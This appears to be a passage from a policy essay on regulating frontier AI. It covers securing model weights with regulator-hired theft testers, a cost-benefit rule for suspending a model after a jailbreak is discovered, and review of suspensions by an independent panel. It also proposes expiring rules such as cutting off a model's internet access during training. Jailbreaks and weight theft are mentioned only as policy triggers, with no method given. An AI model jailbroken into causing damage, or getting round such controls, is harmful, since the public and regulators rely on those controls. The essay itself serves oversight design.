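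Security for model weights must come first, because no later order can recall a stolen copy. Engineers already know many of the necessary controls, such as limiting who can copy the weights and recording every access. An inspector can check these as easily as the distance between two cables in a nuclear plant. But a company can have every required control and still be vulnerable to theft, so the regulator should also choose and pay testers to try to steal the weights. They should work on the company's premises so that testing doesn't create a second copy.

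Now suppose the model is on sale and an official learns of a jailbreak. Withdrawing the model would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and the jailbreak could lead to $10 billion of damage. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance of that damage is more than 5%. No monitor can measure that chance, so the official has to judge it, perhaps from secret evidence. The official could suspend the model at once for up to seven days, but only an independent panel cleared to see the evidence could extend the suspension. The suspension would lapse if officials presented no case, but if they did present one, it would continue for a few days while the panel decided.

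In June 2026 the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under this procedure, the Commerce Department would have had to defend them to an outside panel after a week. Whether or not the panel agreed with the department, other developers would have learned something from its decision about what officials consider dangerous, even if the decision was heavily edited.

The regulator should review the division between rules and discretion every year. If several safety cases rely on the same safeguard and it works in practice, the regulator can turn it into a rule. It could already require developers to cut off a model's internet access during training. Each new rule should have an expiry date. Otherwise the regulator may end up like the NRC, granting hundreds of exemptions from a requirement that no longer fits.
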